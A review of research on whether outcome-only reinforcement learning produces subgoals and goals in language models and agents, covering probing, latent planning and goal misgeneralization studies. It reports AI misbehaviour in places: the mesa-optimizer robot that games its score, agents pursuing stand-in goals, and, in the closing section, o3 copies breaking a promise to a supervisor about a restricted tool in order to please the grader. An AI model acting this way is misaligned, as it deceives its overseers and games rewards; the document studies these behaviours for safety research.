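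Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote. A *macro* step combines a sequence of legal steps into one, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". A *parallel* step makes several separate replacements at once. At first, the model mostly got better at ordinary single steps. Macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps at about 12,500. Parallel steps came later still.

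The discovery of new macro rules peaked at around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training, most of the macro steps the model wrote were reused from earlier. A model trained with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also discovered fewer macro rules and reused them less.

Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because it had to include consecutive steps that shorten a string. In a control, pretraining included about the same overall share of these steps but fewer in a row, and the macro steps did not develop in the same way. So training on the reward built longer procedures from short runs of steps already present in pretraining.

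In the letter puzzle, the model could have memorized useful strings, since every macro is a fixed string. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first showed it how to remove one logic gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew about logic. They then used GRPO to reward correct final answers.

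Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 problems that fit the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts per problem. All these solutions used at least one valid macro step. The model applied two such steps correctly in all 42 test circuits that called for them, although the variables had new names each time. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a related step, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. Memorized strings can't explain this, because the model had never seen the step demonstrated and its training hadn't required it.

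It is less clear whether any of this amounts to a new *subgoal*. A macro step resembles what Sutton and colleagues call an option, because it packages several actions into a reusable unit. But going straight from "bae" to "a" skips the intermediate result, "bc". The length limit made skipping it worthwhile, so the model learned to write fewer intermediate results. The network may still compute "bc" internally, or it may go directly to the answer, and the study can't distinguish the two because it examines only the model's output. It shows that a final reward can create new procedures, but doesn't establish that it creates new subgoal representations.

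### When each side is right

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have mostly studied models in different starting conditions. What reinforcement learning can do depends on whether the base model ever produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out individual steps when told which one to take.

If the model can already carry out the steps and combine them, rewarding final answers mainly makes it succeed more often, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may produce combinations that were practically unavailable before, as in the letter puzzle. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

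Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, including both kinds. Three small language models received different preparation and then the same GRPO training. These are their pass@1 scores before and after GRPO:

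| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

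In the third row, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem before GRPO, and only Gemma learned anything from it. Qu checked Gemma's training problems and found that it had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. They also show that a model with a pass@k of zero on test problems can still earn some reward in training.

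The reward here was stricter than an outcome-only reward, because the program checked every intermediate result as well as the final answer. Like an outcome-only reward, it gave nothing for partial progress, but it also gave nothing for a right answer reached by wrong steps. This made rewarded attempts rarer, so an outcome-only reward might have helped some of the models that failed.

Rare successes also mattered a great deal in other experiments. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a delay of about 40 steps, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned. They also report that a more detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. For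 a mathematics problem, they gave partial credit for each of five parts of the solution.

Knowing the separate steps of a task makes it easier for a model to learn to combine them, but the model still has to practise combining them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), about 18,000 examples of separate skills prepared a model well for reinforcement learning on the combined task, while a comparable set of examples of the combined task did not. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on separate skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks, but that training never rewarded the combined tasks.

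Qu's framework explains most of the disagreement, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because there is no principled cut-off for how often a model must succeed and a real mathematics problem can be divided into steps in many ways. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps adds anything beyond measuring how often the model succeeds.

Such a test can mislead, as the second row of the table shows. Those models had learned the second operation only as part of combined examples. When asked to perform it alone, they were right at most 1% of the time, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO made those solutions much more common. Evidently, a model can know how to use a step within a longer procedure without being able to perform it reliably alone. If subgoals work the same way, testing for one in isolation could miss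 it.

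## Are a reasoning model's subgoals in its activations or only in its written text?

Most of the evidence about language models so far concerns what they write. When a model writes a subgoal such as "first, isolate x", its activations will probably encode it afterwards, because the text becomes part of the model's input. It is harder to establish whether the activations encode the subgoal before the model writes it. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that give reasons for their decisions, makes the same point about probes. A probe's agreement with a model's stated reason is informative if the probe uses activations from before the reasoning starts, but a probe on later activations may only be recovering what the model has already written.

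### Text as memory

A transformer can look back at every token it has written, so a model that writes out its reasoning may have little need to store a plan in its activations. Suppose a model solves the grid with the key and the chest as a word puzzle. If it writes "I need the key first", it can reread that sentence at every later step and only has to work out the next move towards the key. It can leave the route to the chest until it has the key.

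In the extreme case, the one-layer transformer of Ran-Milo and colleagues writes long chains of correct steps with no information about where they lead. A reward for the final answer doesn't discourage such long chains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, lost no reward for writing longer responses.

Just before a reasoning model writes "I need the key first", something in its activations must make that sentence more likely than "I should walk to the chest". So the activations probably encode some subgoals at least briefly, and researchers can measure how far in advance of the written text this happens.

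### Reading ahead with Tele-Lens

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* with a probe they call Tele-Lens. They used Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and a model they trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning by default. They trained the second model with GRPO on 48,000 problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, so its training signal was close to outcome-only.

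The probe takes the activations $h$ at one token and one layer, and computes

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(hA)\,B\,L\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are tables of weights that the researchers trained, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $L$ is the model's own output layer, which they left unchanged. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. On 12 kinds of task, they trained versions of the probe to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning.

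In one task, a model must say whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence, such as the 7s in 71270777577717. The GRPO-trained model got 98.3% of these problems right by counting in writing. The probe gave the right answer a probability of only 51% after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 97% after it had counted the last. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 51% and 94%.

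So the model doesn't work out the answer before it writes out the count. But this is weak evidence about planning, because a person who decides to count the 7s has a plan without knowing the answer until the end. The subgoal would be "count the 7s", and the probe tested only for the final answer.

Predicting the next tokens from activations comes closer to testing for subgoals. In the GRPO-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens. It fell less on tasks like counting digits, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" planning horizon. However, a model could express a subgoal such as "look for a common factor" in many different words, so its activations could encode the subgoal without encoding the exact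 tokens.

The probe for length avoids this problem, since a model with a complete plan might know roughly how long its solution will be. Predictions were good for counting digits, but the probe could infer the answer from the length of the sequence. It was unreliable on a task where the model has to follow links from one point to another and the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the points are. Tele-Lens is more powerful than a linear probe, so its failures are more informative, but they don't rule out a plan in a form that nobody probed for.

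Xu, Yu and colleagues didn't change any activations. They also didn't probe the 7B model before reinforcement learning, so their study can't show whether the training lengthened or shortened the horizon.

### The answer, the length and the progress

Other results suggest that models encode more information in advance. Even Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens on questions about everyday knowledge, such as what is more likely to happen to trees in a drought. On almost all tasks, though, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer.

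In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to predict how far a model had got through its reasoning. For example, at token 2,000 of a solution that ends at token 8,000, progress is 25%. They divided progress into ten equal ranges, so guessing at random would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 36% of the time.

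As they point out, the probe may partly be reading token position. If most solutions end at around 5,000 tokens, a probe that only counts tokens will beat chance but do worse on unusually long solutions. Accuracy did fall to 21% on solutions of more than 16,000 tokens. Even a perfect progress signal wouldn't be a subgoal, because it would show how much of the solution is complete but not what the model is trying to do next.

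In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed blocks of activations into short codes, without using supervised probes. They then measured the *mutual information* between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The activations before the output contained information about tokens well beyond the next one when a task required looking ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't use, much as Leela's network seems to represent lines of play it doesn't choose.

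This is more consistent with Tele-Lens than it might seem, because both studies find that the horizon depends on the task, and most written reasoning may not require a long one. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare settings and say that it isn't a direct measure of planning. Information about a later token could be a subgoal or a forecast that doesn't affect the choice of earlier steps.

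### How deep a plan can a model discover?

A stricter test is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning and give it a problem that it can solve only by planning. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) does this with *star graphs*, in which several branches of equal length extend from a starting point. The model sees all the links in scrambled order, the starting point and a target at the end of one branch. It must immediately output the first point on the way to the target.

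Here is an example with three branches of three points each:

- Links: 7–3, 5–9, 8–11, 1–14, 5–2, 12–7, 9–1, 5–12, 2–8
- Start: 5
- Target: 14

The start, 5, links to 9, 2 and 12. Each of these links to only one other point, so the nearby links don't show which is right, and a guess succeeds a third of the time. The easiest method is to work backwards from 14, whose only link goes to 1. The other link from 1 goes to 9, which links to 5, so the answer is 9. The model has to take these three steps within a single pass through its layers, without writing down 1 or anything else.

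Working backwards like this is a simple example of finding subgoals. To reach 14, the path must first reach 1, and before that, 9. A model that does this in its activations has worked out intermediate goals from a final one.

The researchers used supervised training on the final answer, not reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its steps. Like an outcome-only reward, this training signal contains nothing about the intermediate points. But it is more informative than a reward because it always supplies the right answer, which a rewarded model has to find itself. So there is little reason to expect a final reward to work better here, though the study didn't test one.

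To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the researchers converted accuracy into a *skill* score. With $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Random guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and counted a depth as within a model's reach if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one of these. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth:

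| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none (examples in the prompt) | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, and GPT-5.4, a far larger model from March 2026, managed only two more steps. Increasing the small transformer from 8 layers to 32 didn't help either. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so the researchers put solved examples in its prompt instead. They also turned off its hidden reasoning. The figure of seven steps overstates how far GPT-5.4 was reliable, because its skill was nearly perfect only up to depth 4 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.76 at depth 6.

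The models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought them up to chance. Then they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it memorized its training graphs. The all-or-nothing signal explains the abruptness. On a six-step graph, a model that correctly traces four steps back from the target still has to guess which neighbour of the start to name, so a partly correct method does no better than chance.

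The models seem to have trouble mainly with discovering the method, rather than carrying it out. Models that had learned from five-step graphs did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps learned nothing. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a later point on the correct branch, an error that made up 95% of the total for Qwen2.5-7B. In the example above, a model might answer 1 instead of 9 if it traced back from the correct endpoint and stopped too soon.

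The difficulty disappeared when the researchers trained a model to write out the backward steps. It solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest they tried, after only 20 updates. This training both let the model write and taught it which steps to write, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers then taught the small transformer to write the steps and gradually removed the written steps from its training. Without writing anything, it then solved two-branch graphs of depth 6 perfectly, twice the depth it had reached without this training.

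The limit of five or seven steps may not be fixed. GPT-4o learned five-step graphs with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but failed with 4, while Qwen3-32B learned them with 4 and 5 branches but failed with 2, 3 and 10. Four branches can't be inherently harder than five, so luck in training probably matters. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 examples, although more data reportedly didn't raise the limit for the open models.

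These experiments deliberately left out easier graphs. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that learning to reason in written steps also depends on easy examples. Ordinary training contains problems of every difficulty, so models may learn deeper latent planning from it than these experiments suggest.

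Xu, Jettkant and Ruis have only indirect evidence of what happens inside the models. When the small transformer succeeded on graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between the target and the start. When it failed, its attention was spread roughly evenly. They didn't probe for the intermediate points or change them, which would be a good way to test whether the model represents "reach 1" as a step towards 14.

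### Planning for a word

Hanna and Ameisen did change activations, but they studied much shorter plans. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences in which a model should choose "an" over "a" because a word like "accountant" comes next.

Most answers in the test take "a", so a model that always chooses "a" is usually right, and the two smallest models did this. Larger models got more of the "an" cases right, but accuracy on those cases passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters. On a similar task about dogs, the smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

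Hanna and Ameisen split the models' computation into simpler features and found some that represented "accountant" before the models had written "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where the models had failed greatly improved performance, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. This is good causal evidence of a plan, though the plan covers only a word or two.

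Planning was much weaker over longer spans. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and replaced the features for its rhyme sound with those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the rhyme didn't prepare for it. When the last word of the new line was removed, a model steered towards the new rhyme was no more likely to produce it after that line than after the original one. The best signs of preparation were in short phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model chose "rabbit" as its rhyme in advance and built the line around it.

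Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why pretraining might not encourage planning. During pretraining, the model always continues from human text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so its mistakes stay in the text. Hanna and Ameisen propose that this may put more pressure on models to plan, but they didn't test it. The pressure may be weak in written reasoning, where a model can often repair a bad step by writing "wait" and starting again.

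### Estimates of success

Training on a final reward might also produce a value function in the activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in several models, including versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards. They used temporal-difference errors to train a small two-layer probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. When they then removed most of its inputs, the probe kept its accuracy with fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, which they call "value neurons".

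They set the top 1% of these units to zero in four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while removing random units left it at 74.6%. In one of these layers, they also measured accuracy on two tests of factual recall, which changed by less than 4 points.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Some of the units may have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could damage the model regardless of what they represent. Reasoning also takes many more tokens than recalling a fact, so errors have more chances to build up.

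The researchers also identified "dopamine neurons", which track how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. They estimated that chance by having the model finish the solution several times from each point. If two of eight attempts succeed before a paragraph and six of eight after it, the paragraph raised the chance by 0.5, as picking up the key did for the half-trained agent. In one example, a neuron's activation rose sharply when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a logical error. But the researchers trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3, and smaller changes would be harder to detect.

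A subgoal representation has to exist before the model takes a step and has to differ depending on the step. Neither signal meets both conditions. The estimate of success doesn't specify what to do. A model might have a 60% chance of solving an equation whether it is about to factorize it or complete the square, so raising or lowering the estimate can't specify which method to use. The paragraph signal marks useful steps, but only after the model has taken them.

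These estimates may also add little to what can be predicted from the text alone. In the tests by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, value neurons predicted success before the model started writing, with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the question's length scored 0.62. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe for correctness with a baseline that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.81 both times, while the baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. Both differences were smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

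They also looked for the step at which a solution became almost impossible to rescue. No single probe located it better than a rule that used only the length of the solution. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find this step failed to beat the rule in all ten runs.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

If the activations contain little of the plan, the written subgoals may be the ones that matter, but only if the model depends on what it writes. Qwen3-32B probably does in the digit-counting task, because the answer can't be read from its activations until the count is complete, and it does no better than chance without written reasoning. On questions of everyday knowledge, where the activations contain a rough answer from the start, the written steps may contribute much less.

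A more direct test is to change a written step and let the model continue. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, did this for another purpose. They took solutions that a small model had got right and planted arithmetic errors in an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. In one set of about 300 solutions, the model still reached the right answer in about two thirds. In those cases it must have detected the error or worked around it, so the final answer didn't simply follow from the written numbers. But they changed numbers, not subgoals. A closer test would replace a subgoal such as "first find the price of one ticket" with a different first step.

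A model's hidden states can also lead to the correct answer when its written reasoning goes wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that 17% of the hidden states from one model's reasoning, and 28% from another's, led to the right answer when the researchers transplanted them into a run without reasoning. Some of these states came from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then used the successful and unsuccessful states to build a direction for each question, which raised one model's accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. But they had used the correct answers to identify the successful states, so each direction might just encode the answer to its own question. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task brought no improvement, so these results show no sign of a general step such as "count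 first".

Training on final answers may bring a model's stated reasons somewhat closer to the right ones. In *Why2Speak*, the share of stated reasons that matched the correct label rose from 37.8% to 42.5% after reinforcement learning for accuracy, and to 47.4% when the reward also covered faithfulness. *Why2Speak* notes that a model can state the right reason without having used it.

### The same model before and after training

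To find out how outcome-only training changes subgoal representations, researchers need to probe and intervene on the same model before and after that training. No published study seems to have done this for subgoals, but two have followed other kinds of representation through training.

Bangera and Gupta examined 13 copies of OLMo-2-1B saved during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. For each copy, they trained probes to detect planted errors. The scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend over training. A probe could tell early copies from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but hardly better than chance during the reasoning. They conclude that the training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of errors.

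Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little change to explain. The first copy of the model also came from step 200 of training, so the comparison misses anything the model learned before then. Recognizing an error is also different from having a subgoal, since a model could get better at choosing its next step while its ability to detect a wrong sum stayed the same.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, come closer. They trained three small language models with GRPO to play single moves in noughts and crosses, and examined the activations before, during and after training. They scored how cleanly different labels separated the boards along the main axis of a compressed view of the activations. These are the scores for a middle layer of their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

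| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 |
| Which boards are mirror images or rotations | 26 | 12 |

The strategic situation includes, for example, having to block the opponent's line, which is the closest thing here to a subgoal. The score for the strategic situation more than doubled but remained far below the score for the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already in the prompt, and that training neither added nor removed information about these concepts.

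A low score doesn't show that a concept is unimportant, because a pattern that accounts for little of the variation can still decide the move. The interventions located the decision in the later layers, not in the patterns that dominate the middle ones. The reward depended on whether each move was legal or the best available, not on winning. A full search of the game had already identified the best moves, so the model, like Leela, needed only to reproduce the search's choice.

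## Can a useful step become a goal in its own right?

In the grid with the key and the chest, the agent always picks up the key before it earns anything. One agent could learn to pursue the key only as a way to open the chest, which makes the key a subgoal. Another could learn to pursue both keys and chests for their own sake, which makes the key a terminal goal. (An agent that pursued only the key would stop after picking it up and earn nothing.) Both agents make the same ten moves and receive the same reward of 1, so a training method that depends only on actions and rewards treats them alike. A probe that detects when the key is next could also give the same output for both, so it might not distinguish instrumental planning from pursuing the key for its own sake.

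### A button and a lamp

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the ambiguity with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is on, and only the button can turn it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The two goals differ in principle because the reward arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press, but training selects systems for their behavior, which is the same in both cases.

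A mesa-optimizer is a trained system with an objective of its own, which may be a stand-in for the reward. For example, a cleaning robot might pursue sweeping dusty floors, which earns a good score until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The robot is much like the agent that picks up and drops the key for a bonus, except that nobody rewarded the robot for the sweeping itself.

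Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour stand-ins. First, they save computation. An agent that values keys directly doesn't have to work out in every maze that keys open chests and that opening chests earns reward. Likewise, a child who cared only about having descendants would have no reason to avoid stubbing a toe until it worked out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Second, training improves a network in small steps. An agent has to know how to reach the key in either case, but pursuing it as a means also requires knowing that it opens the chest, so valuing the key for its own sake may develop first.

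Both arguments are informal, and the first is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary value function also saves computation by giving a higher value to states in which the agent has the key. The key is a terminal goal only if that value stays high after the key stops being useful.

### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reasons from the training method instead of an objective. In a policy gradient, the reward only scales the weight updates, and the agent need not represent it or want it to be high. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. In Turner's example, someone rewards an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. Because its network is mostly processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, training strengthens its responses to those things, not a desire for reward.

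On this view, the agent in the grid may have one tendency to approach keys when it has none and another to approach chests when it has a key, rather than a single objective. Each tendency grew stronger because it preceded reward, and the first need not refer to the chest. There may then be no clear answer to whether approaching keys is a means or an end. Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that the reward doesn't determine what the agent pursues, but they differ on how unified its goals are likely to be.

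### Two motives with the same reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide an equation that makes the ambiguity more exact. They give every attempt a score $s$ for how much it shows some trait, such as going along with a user's suggestion. If ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an attempt's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

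$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The first term is positive when the trait tends to occur in attempts that training makes more likely, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. The second term covers changes in the score of the *same* attempt, which can happen when the trait is something inside the network.

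The two agents in the grid make the same ten moves, whatever their motive. The motive therefore can't be more common in the attempts that training favours, so the first term is zero. Training could still change the motive through the second term, as a side effect of changing the weights, but the equation doesn't predict the direction. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked real changes in small language models, but their experiments didn't test the second term, which matters most for this question. They kept it at zero, either by studying traits visible in the output or by training only the layers after the one they measured.

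A model's motive might also vary from one attempt to the next, especially if it writes out its reasons. According to *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training can amplify the one the model initially favours. Suppose a model fetches the key as a means in 50% of attempts, fetches it for its own sake in 10%, and fails in 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both kinds of success have an advantage of 0.4. In the simplest policy gradient, the expected update to each option's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 for the first motive and 0.04 for the second. This update raises the first to about 59% and leaves the second at about 10%.

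Training on human writing before reinforcement learning could help keep a language model's subgoals from becoming goals in their own right. People usually write about keys as things that open other things, so a model first trained on their writing may mostly treat keys that way too.

### Spare keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in Keys and Chests, a set of mazes where only opening chests earned a reward and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agents still collected spare keys.

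The agents delayed their reward by collecting the spare keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that agents may have learned this goal partly because agents succeed at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

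But taking every key was also a good strategy throughout training. An agent that treated keys only as a means of opening chests, and had never needed to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, would still take every key in the test. So would an agent with a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key. The attempts to reach the displayed keys look more like a habit, since they achieve nothing on any sensible account of the agent's goals.

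*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this environment to compare agents that value only chests with agents that also value keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best behaviour for the two goals is similar, though an agent that values keys collects them somewhat too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, that agent usually takes long detours. Valuing keys therefore reduces an agent's reward only slightly in mazes with plenty of chests.

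A small number of more informative training episodes can make a large difference. In CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it in the test, the agents generally ran to the end and ignored it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents much less likely to do this.

Results from CoinRun also give some support to Turner's picture of an agent without a single objective. The agent's value function assigned high value to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The same agent's value function and policy had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

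### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of another of these agents. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ended the episode. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze, so heading for that corner was a useful step. The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged.

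The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many others it went towards the corner, even though the cheese was visible elsewhere. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

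About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations also often drew the agent towards a chosen spot.

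Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network's moves. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each target. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner.

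Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels might only represent the cheese's location. The researchers also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the activations and subtracted that change. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, but adding the change again didn't make the agent seek cheese more. Changing where the cheese appears to be would redirect an agent whether it pursued cheese as a means or as an end.

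A representation of the corner would be more relevant here, since the corner was only a step towards the reward. Mini and colleagues found a change to the activations that made the agent go to the corner more often, but subtracting that change didn't make it go there less often. They derived the change by comparing mazes whose top right points were at different heights, so it too may have more to do with the maze's layout than with any goal.

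### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward function with how well it fits a simple rule that turns observations into moves. When they tried it on artificial paths in a grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to a goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. But the test treats every candidate goal as the agent's final goal, so it can't show whether the agent seeks that location as a step towards another goal.

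Making the key useless partway through an episode doesn't settle whether the agent values it for its own sake either. An agent that still fetches the key may not have recognized that it is useless, and an agent that ignores the key may still value it for its own sake, but less than a quick route to the chest.

More training could teach the agent to recognize useless keys, but it would also penalize fetching them. An agent that had valued keys for their own sake might then lose that goal, and the researcher would no longer be testing the original agent. Researchers need a way to change an agent's beliefs about what a step leads to without rewarding or penalizing the step itself.

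### Pleasing the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried roughly this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The step they studied was pleasing the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's attempts. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They then fine-tuned each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, about what the grader rewards and what somebody else prefers.

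For every test they made two versions of the model with opposite beliefs. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the *grader gap* for a behaviour $f$ as

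$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means the model believes the grader rewards $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means it believes the developer prefers the opposite. If the model favors neither the grader nor the developer, the gap should be about zero.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. This is how often it broke the promise:

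| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

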